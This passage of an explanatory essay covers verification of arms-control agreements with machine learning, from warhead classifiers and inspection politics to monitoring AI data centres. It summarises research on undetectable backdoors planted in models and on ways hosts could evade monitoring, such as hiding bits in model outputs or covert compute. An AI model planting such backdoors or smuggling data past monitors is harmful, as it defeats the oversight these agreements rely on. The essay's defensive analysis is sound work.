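The paper also borrows the idea of repeated rounds from cryptography. In the textbook example, someone claims to know the password to a door inside a ring-shaped cave, and a challenger picks at random which way they must come out. A liar has a one-in-two chance of passing each round, so the chance of passing 16 rounds is 1 in 65,536. Repetition helps there because the liar's chance in each round is independent of the others. But a fake that exploits a fault in a network could pass every time, however often the host rearranged the wall. Each round also gives the inspecting state another scrambled picture of the same object, and the paper does not calculate how much the pictures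 would reveal together.

Another Chinese team, He, Wang and colleagues (2024), tried a simpler model in *Study on Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technology Based on Physical Encryption*. They combine scrambled measurements with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an object according to the most similar known examples. This rule is easy to explain to a diplomat, but the device has to store the examples, and the host will want to be sure that they contain no secrets.

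### The flaw that no efficient test can find

Either rival could plant a backdoor in a network it trains, just as it could in a chip it builds. Even if inspectors test the finished model thoroughly, that may not be enough to find the backdoor, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

A *backdoor* is a hidden flaw that lets someone with a secret key change the model's answer at will. Let *h* be an honestly trained model that answers 1 or −1, and *g* a rigged one. The theorem says that a dishonest trainer can produce *g* with two properties:

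- Anyone who has the key can turn an input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ for which *g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*).
- For every efficient test *D*, the difference |P(*D* flags *g*) − P(*D* flags *h*)| is negligible, meaning too small for any realistic amount of testing to reveal.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions. One covers any model but limits the tester to feeding it inputs and looking at the answers. If digital signatures are secure, which most internet commerce also relies on, the tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the rigged and honest models differ.

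In the other version, the tester sees everything, including the model's weights and the training data. The trainer can still hide the flaw by following the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampering only with the initial random numbers. This version covers only two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain problems, such as finding a faint pattern in heavy noise, are too hard for any computer to solve in practice. Cryptographers widely believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

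The theorem shows that a rigged model can exist, but it does not show that any particular model is rigged. The version that assumes full access to the model does not cover the deep networks a state might use. Still, the theorem means that a government cannot clear a rival's model by testing alone, however many test cases it has.

Random fluctuations in radiation counts give warhead monitoring some natural protection, because they can hide small changes in the altered input *x*′ that the cheat has to get into the device. A detector that records 10,000 neutrons will typically be off by about 100, which would hide a change of a few counts. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence, in which the user deliberately adds noise to every input. It works only if the user knows roughly how large the cheat's alterations can be, because a cheat who expects the noise can prepare larger ones.

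Further training by the user may not help either, since flaws planted with the method that works on any model can survive it. Flaws planted through bad training data may be easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues expected existing statistical tests to expose them, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

In 2025 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other computer scientists published *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which shows how to remove some backdoors without finding them. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule *f*. Then for any random *r*,

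*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

To check a suspicious input *x*, the user asks the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, which each look like ordinary random inputs, and subtracts the second answer from the first. A trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. Repeating this with many values of *r* averages out ordinary mistakes. The method works only if the true rule is close to a simple mathematical form, in which case the states could often write the rule down and do without a large network.

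### Publishing the model or hiding it

A host has little reason to accept a model's results if it can't examine the model, but with a copy it can try millions of inputs at home until it finds some the model gets wrong.

Cryptographers publish their methods and keep only a short key secret, which they can replace if someone steals it. But nobody has a list of a model's blind spots, and removing them means retraining the model. A host could also steal a copy of the model without anyone noticing. It would then gain as much as if the model had been published, while the inspecting state went on trusting the model.

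Publishing the model is riskier when the host can more freely change what the monitor measures. A host that finds neutron counts that would mislead a warhead monitor must still build an object that produces them, and the laws of physics leave few ways to do so. In a data centre, the host has far more freedom because it controls the software that generates the signals. Publication therefore looks like the better choice for warheads.

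Publishing a neural network does not make its workings understandable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with nuclear inspections, where experts can independently check physical measurements. Methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all experts accept.

The states could also publish the data and the training method, train, say, 20 models from different random numbers, and pick one at random on the day of the inspection. A fake that fools six of the 20 would have a 30 per cent chance of passing one inspection, but only a 0.2 per cent chance of passing five with a fresh draw each time. But models trained on the same data tend to share blind spots, so a fake that fools six may well fool all 20.

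### Training it together

Joint training guards against tampering by the trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest generating the random numbers jointly, so that neither side controls them. Each state could choose a secret number, send the other a digital fingerprint of it, and reveal the number only after both fingerprints have arrived. Training would start from the sum of the two numbers, which is random as long as at least one state chose honestly. Both states would then run the same program on the same data and compare the finished models. This works only if the procedure is fixed, because a supplier that contributes expertise has many more places to hide a change.

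The states also have to agree on the data, which will usually come from simulations, and they could dispute which simulation software to use. Lyu and colleagues used MCNP, a program from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and Komkov and colleagues used one from Sandia. A rival might prefer open-source software, whose code it can inspect.

de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, show what this might look like. Their model estimates the size of a very small nuclear test from gamma rays that the debris emits months later. They simulated 66 million measurements, mainly with open-source programs. For a limit equivalent to 1 kilogram of TNT, the model classified tests within 100 grams of the limit correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. For a limit of 10 kilograms, it flagged 13 per cent of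 legal 9-kilogram tests and missed 2 per cent of illegal 13-kilogram ones. Its accuracy fell sharply on tests outside the range of its training examples, so they recommend training on wide ranges.

One paper points out that the inspecting state fully controls only the training part of the method, and suggests publishing the data and models so that others can train their own. A host would probably want equal control, which open data makes possible. The paper's model also classified tests nearly as well with 45 of its 82 inputs, so negotiators would have fewer inputs to agree on.

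### Using two models

Each state could also train its own model, as with seismic data, and the device could run both models. Two passes would clear the object, two failures would count against it, and disagreement would lead to a review. A flaw planted by one state would then affect only its own model.

The reviews could become frequent. If each model wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine warheads, independently of the other, they will disagree on

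2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 2 per cent

of them, or about 20 in 1,000. If both are wrong 14 per cent of the time, like the Sandia network, they will disagree on 24 per cent. A host whose own model passed everything could also turn every failure into a review, so the review has to use a different measurement, such as a template check, and the host must not be able to refuse it. The device also reveals slightly more, because it releases two answers about each object.

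### Controlling updates

If the model is frozen, both states can keep an identical copy and check before each inspection that its fingerprint matches that of the model in the device. But warheads change, though more slowly than mines or data centres. About every 14 years, half of a warhead's remaining plutonium-241 turns into americium, which alters the warhead's gamma rays. A frozen model trained only on young warheads might eventually reject old ones.

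Each update again raises the question of who trained the model. If either state can veto updates, a host that has found a blind spot can block the fix. If the inspecting state can update the model alone, it could plant a flaw. The states could require that every update be trained jointly, like the original, and run the old and new versions side by side for a time before relying on the new one. If the host still refused a correction, the old model could stay in use, but inspectors would gain the right to extra checks by another method.

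### Proving that the agreed model ran

Comparing fingerprints doesn't help if the device displays the right one while running something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem of untrusted suppliers for AI chips. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need to trust the displayed fingerprint. The host would run the model on its own machine and prove that the agreed model, applied to the recorded measurement, gave the answer "genuine". The inspector would check the proof on a separate machine without seeing the measurement.

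In *TeleSparse*, Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson work on proofs of this kind for neural networks and treat large modern ones as the difficult case. A warhead classifier could be much smaller, so the proofs might be practical. Alternatively, a computer can run a network on data that stay encrypted throughout, though Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that this encryption makes the data vastly larger.

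The proof would not reveal a flaw planted in the model, so the states would still need to train the model together. It also would not show that the measurement came from the warhead. A host could feed in an old recording of a genuine warhead and validly prove that the model accepts it. To prevent this, the detector would have to seal each measurement as it made it, using parts simple enough for both sides to inspect. Kowitt and colleagues have simplified the circuit that processes the signal, but they leave the detector, its power supply and the cables for later work.

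## Inspector access and the fear of spying

An inspector standing next to a warhead detector can make sure that nobody feeds it an old recording, but can also count the guards and see what is parked in the next bay. *The technology of verification*, from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that verification uses exactly the same instruments and techniques as military intelligence. A host that is complying with the treaty may therefore still refuse to let inspectors in.

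### Why states turn down deals that would help both

States could save a lot of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they seldom do. The obvious answer is that each side fears secret cheating, but a state could dispel that fear by letting its rival look around. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because the rival would see too much. Their reasoning goes like this:

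1. Weapons are expensive, and so is responding to a rival's weapons. An agreement spares both sides these costs. The saving, *S*, is the most that the inspecting state can offer a host for complying.
2. The host may still want to cheat in secret. It will comply only if inspectors are likely enough to catch it, which sets a minimum level of openness.
3. Openness also shows the inspecting state things that would help it in a war, such as where to aim. Past a certain point, it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. This sets a maximum.
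4. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement can last, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

The minimum comes from comparing what a cheater expects to lose with what it expects to gain. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, the host complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches a secret weapons programme in a given period, λ the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, *G* the host's gain if it does, and *k* the programme's cost. The cheater loses *S* if inspectors catch it, and also if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes obvious. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If λ is 10 per cent, τ has to be at least a third to deter cheating. If λ is 20 per cent, τ has to be at least 88 per cent. So the faster a state can build the weapon, the more access its rival will want.

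If visits revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of cheating immediately and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. The model assumes that monitors never raise false alarms. Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote that false alarms make deals harder to sustain, because a host may be punished even if it complied. In the example with λ at 10 per cent, a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would raise the required detection rate from 33 to about 44 per cent.

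Their most striking case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the office that guarded him, which had also hidden the weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Morić and Korda's view that a refusal to explain is a good sign of cheating would have misled them.

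Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, including to France, an ally counting on British protection. The same governments did manage to limit battleships, which take years to build in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not how much an agreement would have saved. Arms control is also only relatively rare. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states.

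### Which technologies are easier to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines two features of the technology that states are trying to limit. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military version from its civilian one, and integration is how widely armed forces and industry use it. Inspectors need closer access when the two versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

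| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version looks different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits, at first checked by satellite | Warships, tanks, aircraft: limits, checked from a distance or by restricted visits |
| **Military version looks the same** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

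Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". In the late 1970s, Washington and Moscow tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused and could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration later told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions could reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems.

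The pattern holds across 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe scored each one themselves, and only as high or low. States may also have had other reasons not to limit cyber weapons, such as finding them useful. Vaynman and Volpe also put AI in the dead zone, although a large data centre is much easier to see than software.

The two papers disagree about why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles without inspections in 1972, a case that matters for machine learning. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the Soviet Union had begun to put its missiles in silos while its space rockets stayed on large, well-known launch pads. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the space and missile programmes shared those sites and used the same boosters.

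Both changes probably helped, but Vaynman and Volpe's explanation implies a limit on what a better model can do. A model can find differences in an image that analysts have overlooked, but the image won't contain any if the same rocket on the same pad serves both purposes.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The bargaining supports this. The Americans had asked for about 20 in 1960. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had since come down to between two and four, and President Kennedy wrote back that the figure was eight to ten.

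A number of inspections based on seismology would have started from how many events the instruments could not identify. Suppose there are 100 of these a year and inspectors choose which to visit at random. If one is a secret test, three visits have a 3 per cent chance of reaching it, and seven have a 7 per cent chance. If ten are tests, the chances of reaching at least one are 27 and 53 per cent. Seven visits would therefore have been a much better deterrent against a series of tests than three, but neither number offered much protection against a single test.

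A good classifier could help the inspecting state more than four extra visits would. If it cut the unidentified events from 100 to ten without dismissing the test, three visits would have a 30 per cent chance of reaching the test site. The host would also prefer a classifier to extra visits, which would bring in more foreigners.

### Watching the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of Soviet and American missiles, shows how negotiators can reduce what inspectors see. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, since Soviet inspectors could have visited American plants that held radar and stealth secrets.

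In the second round, the Americans asked for permanent access to only one Soviet missile plant, with a sensor at the gate that would detect banned missiles without revealing the technical details of the others. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations elsewhere. The Soviet leadership had decided that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence. The inspections ended after 13 years, and Vaynman and Volpe see this as another way of limiting the damage from disclosure.

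Vaynman explains the timing differently. Each government saw the other's domestic politics changing and was no longer sure that its rival would cheat. This made an agreement worth trying, but only with heavy monitoring in case the rival did cheat. The two accounts fit together well enough, since doubt about cheating can explain why the governments wanted inspections, and the sensor can explain why they could tolerate them. Baker adds that the superpowers accepted inspections of these missiles before they accepted inspections of their more important long-range ones.

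New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors picked a missile, and the host opened its nose and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume inspections, complaining that sanctions made travel harder for its own inspectors.

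When Putin suspended New START in February 2023, he complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russia's bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. He may have had other motives, such as putting pressure on Washington over the war. But the complaint closely matches Coe and Vaynman's argument, because inspections that Russia had tolerated for nine years became more dangerous once the information they gathered might guide a drone. Negotiators who set the terms of access in peacetime can't assume that the host will consider the same inspections as safe later.

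### Who can order a visit and what the host can cover

The test-ban treaty would make inspections hard to order, because 30 of the 51 council members would have to approve each one. That threshold was a late compromise between a simple majority (26) and the two thirds (34) that China wanted. Like Khrushchev's offer of three inspections a year, it had little to do with seismology.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the opposite rule. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host can limit what inspectors see, under rules called "managed access". It can remove documents, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to search a random selection of buildings instead of all of them, and it can restrict the analysis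 of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. But it must make a reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. Vaynman and Volpe report that the chemical industry had pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets.

In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the state that makes it may be accused in return. Hundreds of inspections took place under New START without implying an accusation, because each side had a yearly allowance that it could use without giving a reason. If states want a machine-learning monitor's alarms to lead to inspections, their agreement should probably include a similar allowance. Otherwise, they may be afraid to request an inspection after an alarm.

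The rule on chemical samples is also a useful precedent for a model behind an information barrier. A full analysis of a sample could reveal much about a factory's products, so the host limits the answers inspectors receive.

### What machine learning does to the trade-off

With the same access, a better model lets inspectors catch more cheating, which lowers the minimum openness in Coe and Vaynman's argument. It can also let the rival learn more military secrets, which lowers the maximum. Vaynman (2021) makes this point about AI, drones and small satellites in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. She suggests judging a technology by how much it helps a state monitor without the host's cooperation, whether it allows demonstrable control over the information, and how it affects concealment.

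The balance depends mostly on what the rival gets to keep:

| What the model reads | Help for the agreement | Help for a spy | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings from shared seismic stations | Fewer unexplained events to visit | Little beyond the size and timing of blasts | Easier agreement |
| The rival's own satellite images | Better counts without visits | Considerable, but the rival gets it with or without a treaty | Easier agreement |
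| Footage or detailed logs that leave a sensitive site | More violations found | Work patterns, output and weak points | More spying |
| Measurements that stay inside a sealed device | One agreed answer, with fewer visitors | Very little, if the device is sound | Easier agreement |

Material that leaves a sensitive site becomes more revealing as models improve. Daley argues that a host must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future systems as well as present ones. A promise to delete the data gives little protection, because the host cannot confirm that no copies exist.

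Daley thinks this can become a loop. A host that fears spying releases less data, so the rival becomes less certain that the host is complying. Domestic opponents use the uncertainty to demand stricter monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of spying. A stronger model can speed this up because the host then has more to fear from each piece of data. Daley gives no example of an agreement that failed this way, and the INF talks went in the other direction when Washington asked for less access. But a government with a powerful new model may be tempted to ask for more.

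The INF Treaty also required inspectors who wanted a photograph to ask their escort to take it. Each side received a copy, so the host knew exactly which pictures its rival had. A host today could run its own best model on each picture before handing it over, and withhold any that revealed too much. This would protect it against its rival's current models, provided they are no better than its own, but not against later ones.

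### Why a model still needs inspectors

Inspectors can supply the agreed labels that a monitor needs for calibration, for example by counting the bombers at a base while a satellite passes overhead. New START visits produced warhead counts that could serve the same purpose. Those visits stopped in 2020, so anyone who trains a model on their results has to assume that Russian bases still look and operate as they did then.

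As with surveillance footage, someone also has to check what the model did not flag, so inspectors should spend part of their allowance on sites picked at random. This method is slow. If 18 random visits in a year find no violations, the inspecting state can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 15 per cent of the sites are in breach. Ten years without a violation would lower that limit to under 2 per cent, as long as the host had not changed its behaviour during that time.

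Inspectors can also settle disputes that further analysis cannot. At Lop Nur in 2020, they could have looked for a cavity and for radioactive gas. Finding either would have been far better evidence than another reading of the same faint signals. But even if the test-ban treaty had been in force, one inspection might not have covered both of the locations that the CTBTO published. They are nearly 60 kilometres apart, and the treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction.

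More precise locations would help both governments. If analysts can place an event to within ten kilometres, inspectors have about 310 square kilometres to search. A better model that reduced the error to five kilometres would shrink that area to about 80 square kilometres. Inspectors would be more likely to find a real test site, and the host would have to open only a quarter as much land.

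## Monitoring AI data centres without shared trust

A data centre offers inspectors much less evidence than a suspected nuclear test site, where they can look for a cavity or radioactive gas. The same chips can *train* a forbidden model, by adjusting its internal numbers on huge amounts of data, or run a permitted one to answer customers' questions, which developers call *inference*. An inspector walking between the racks can count the chips but can't tell what they are computing.

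### What an agreement would have to check

Since no treaty limits AI development, researchers have to guess what the rules would be. Cankaya imagines the United States and China agreeing that developers must report new models, that only models on an approved list may be run, and that some uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns, are banned for every model. Other proposals cap the number of operations in a training run. A former American rule required developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

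Baker and colleagues divide the job of verifying such rules into four tasks. The inspecting state has to confirm that:

- the host's declared work really produced the outputs it reports
- the declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires
- the chips in known data centres did no other work
- the host has no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

Monitors inside known data centres cannot help with the last task. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI that located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and could link 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

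Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, a common NVIDIA chip. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 10,000 of them at full speed would reach the American reporting line in

10<sup>26</sup> / (10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds

or about four months. Real training runs go more slowly, but a site near the limit of what satellites can find could probably still pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a year.

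Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced ones. Besides using inspectors and cameras, states could locate chips by measuring how quickly they answer servers in different parts of the world. However, someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answers. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips might train a large model together, so an agreement may have to cover fairly small data centres.

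### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, by which they mean thousands of chips running for months:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Log what each chip runs | Rivals may not trust the chip's suppliers, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Record the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
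| Physical sensors | Check that declared work explains the power a site uses | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately | Their success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies and intercepted messages | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

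If each of the six layers had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch 98 per cent of violations. But the three that rely on people probably don't fail independently, because a government that punishes leaks weakens all three. Those three could start soon, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

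*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that states could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool AI resources for a common goal. States could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but a few years of serious effort would probably change that. Rules on AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify, because the devices move around and armies keep them secret. Governments can prepare now, for example by keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment so that a later inspection would expose less.

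Harack and colleagues prefer devices outside the AI chips, because nobody can fully examine a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. They suggest states could have such devices ready in as little as several months of focused work. That seems optimistic for a complete system, since their own forecast for verifying rules on data centres assumes five years of effort. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the technology needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often be used instead.

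### Following one request through the system

Cankaya has drafted a design that combines taps, stored records and random checks, though nobody has built it. A customer's request would pass through it as follows:

1. The request reaches a sealed-off group of chips over a fibre-optic cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A tap on the cable copies all the traffic.
2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a *hash*, or digital fingerprint, which doesn't reveal what the data are.
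3. The hashes leave over a fibre that splits in two, so that the host and the inspecting state receive the same signal.
4. The host calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The host stores the traffic and keeps a log of what each part of it was.
6. Later, perhaps much later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random.
7. The host feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room inside its data centre. The room holds at least three small computer clusters, one from each state and one from a third party.
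8. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and the log, then runs the model again to see whether it gives the recorded answer.
9. Software on each cluster judges whether the agreement allowed the work.
10. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the room releases the result in an agreed form, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the room and the two states investigate. A cluster could be rigged to cause mismatches, each of which would send its owner one bit of information, so Cankaya wants the states to agree on a limit on the number of mismatches.

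Harack and colleagues propose doing the checking in a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together. One shared site would leave the states fewer rooms to guard, but each host would have to send its most sensitive data out of its own buildings.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up trying to build a powerful chip that two rivals both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip just by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The 500-part circuit for checking warheads avoids this problem because it only has to count neutrons, but rerunning an AI model takes billions of transistors.

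Under Cankaya's design, each state needs to trust only its own computers and a few simple optical parts. The inspecting state can believe the verdict because its own cluster produced it. The host can tolerate a foreign cluster in the room because it sees everything the cluster sends out. Both states can examine the optical parts under a microscope. The splitter, for example, is essentially two strands of glass fused together.

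To rerun a large model, the inspecting state may still need powerful AI chips that it doesn't trust. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple computer in charge of them. This computer gives the chips the input but not the output that the host recorded. A rigged chip can't forge a match to an output it has never received, so it has to do the calculation properly.

This arrangement works better for computing than for warheads. Two computers that run the same program correctly give identical results, so any added information would show up as a difference between them. Radiation readings always vary a little, and a rigged detector could hide a message in that variation.

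### What people still have to guard

The design works only if the tapped cables are the chips' only link to the outside world. Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or guards continuously watch the outer perimeter, the taps' wiring, who enters the data centre and which machines they touch. Sensors also have to detect suspicious radio and sound signals, since a computer can use these, or its power line, to send messages. Inspectors would examine the optical parts at random.

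Cankaya considers it realistic to limit secret signalling from the host's chips to less than about a thousand bits a second, but not to stop it completely. The sealed room needs stricter protection because the inspecting state's cluster handles the host's models and customer data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter, but the room could be as small as three server racks.

The need for guards brings back much of the host's fear of spying, since foreign staff would watch the entrances of some of its most valuable buildings. To reduce the risk, Cankaya suggests using inspectors from mixed backgrounds who watch each other. But his draft does not explain how the states would install the system securely, and it offers no way to find hidden data centres.

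### Three thousand random checks

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a data centre's records come from forbidden work. The chance that *n* random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>*n*</sup>

which comes to about 95 per cent for 3,000 checks. The size of the data centre hardly matters. Cankaya estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips might handle 17 billion requests a day, and 3,000 checks would be just as informative there as in a fleet a tenth of the size.

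The 95 per cent figure depends on several conditions:

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The host fixes its records before it learns which ones the inspecting state will check | The host can keep forbidden work out of the sample |
| Each check recognises forbidden work whenever it meets it | If a check recognises it only half the time, the chance falls to 78 per cent, and the inspecting state needs about 6,000 checks |
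| All the work leaves records | The checks miss any work that has no record |
| Forbidden work makes up at least 0.1 per cent of the records | A single forbidden request among 17 billion has about one chance in six million of turning up in the sample |

Even when every condition holds, an uncertainty of 0.1 per cent across 17 billion requests a day amounts to 17 million requests. States might tolerate that uncertainty for a rule against fraud, where each case does limited harm, but not for a rule against helping people build biological weapons.

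The sum also counts records rather than computing time, and a training run can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks while sending little through the cable that connects them to the outside world. Cankaya would therefore have to put the whole training cluster behind the taps or tap the much faster links between its chips. The host would also have to account for its chips' time. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified work explains 95 per cent of them, the remaining 3.6 million would be enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole month.

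Power readings alone hardly limit what the chips could have done with the rest of their time, because the energy needed for an operation varies so much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured NVIDIA's A100 chip and calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work. If the inspecting state could also rerun the declared work and relied on further restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059. These are upper limits, and a real cheat might manage less. But if 0.059 held for a whole site of 100,000 chips, it would leave room for hidden work equivalent to 5,900 chips, which is about the scale that Baker and colleagues want to detect.

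### Getting the same answer twice

When the inspecting state reruns the host's work, it may get a slightly different answer even if nobody cheated. AI chips round their results, and rounding makes the order of a sum matter. A computer that rounds to three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s together first. AI chips do enormous numbers of such sums in parallel, so the host could blame a suspicious difference on rounding.

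*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that a separate server rerun a random selection of requests, and that a company's security team review only differences between the original and rerun outputs that exceed a set threshold. That may work well inside a company, but rival states would have to agree on the threshold and on who reviews the flagged differences.

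A better solution is to remove the differences. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya ran language models repeatedly on rented NVIDIA chips and got exactly the same numbers each time, provided that certain conditions stayed fixed:

- the type of chip
- the software versions
- the number format of the model's weights
- how the chips divided up the work
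- how many requests the chips processed at once.

Only the number of simultaneous requests changes during normal operation, so the host would have to record one extra whole number each time the model runs. The exception was some models in compressed integer formats, whose software added up partial results in whatever order they finished.

Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several types of NVIDIA chip, down to the last bit. It correctly predicted a complete pass through a model with about four billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, so the inspecting state may not need the same chips as the host. Rounding can also reveal undeclared changes such as major updates to the software libraries, which shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent.

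This is strong evidence that exact recomputation works for inference on NVIDIA hardware. It doesn't show that the method works for training or on chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei, which an agreement with China would have to cover. The program is also slow, and the largest models are hundreds of times bigger than the one it reproduced.

### Limiting what can leave the building

A host state that ran forbidden work in a monitored data centre would still have to get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a gateway for every cable that leaves the building. The gateway hashes the content of the traffic and releases the traffic on a fixed schedule. It also fills the spare fields in each data packet, where the host could hide a message, with random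 numbers that both states generate together.

The largest remaining gap is in the answers that the AI gives. If recomputation has to tolerate small rounding differences, each *token* (a word or part of a word) could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. For a large fleet, that adds up to

200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits a second

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, with every chip busy and the host in control of every answer. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, could carry only about a thousand bits a day. Exact recomputation could shrink the larger gap towards zero, so the two results matter most together.

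*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, also from ICML 2026, bases its check on this limit. The better a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts each output, the less room there is for anything else. The paper proposes three ways to keep the recomputation confidential, one of them cryptographic, but its prototype is still only planned. Cankaya and colleagues have not tested their gateway in hardware either. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

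### The price of a cryptographic proof

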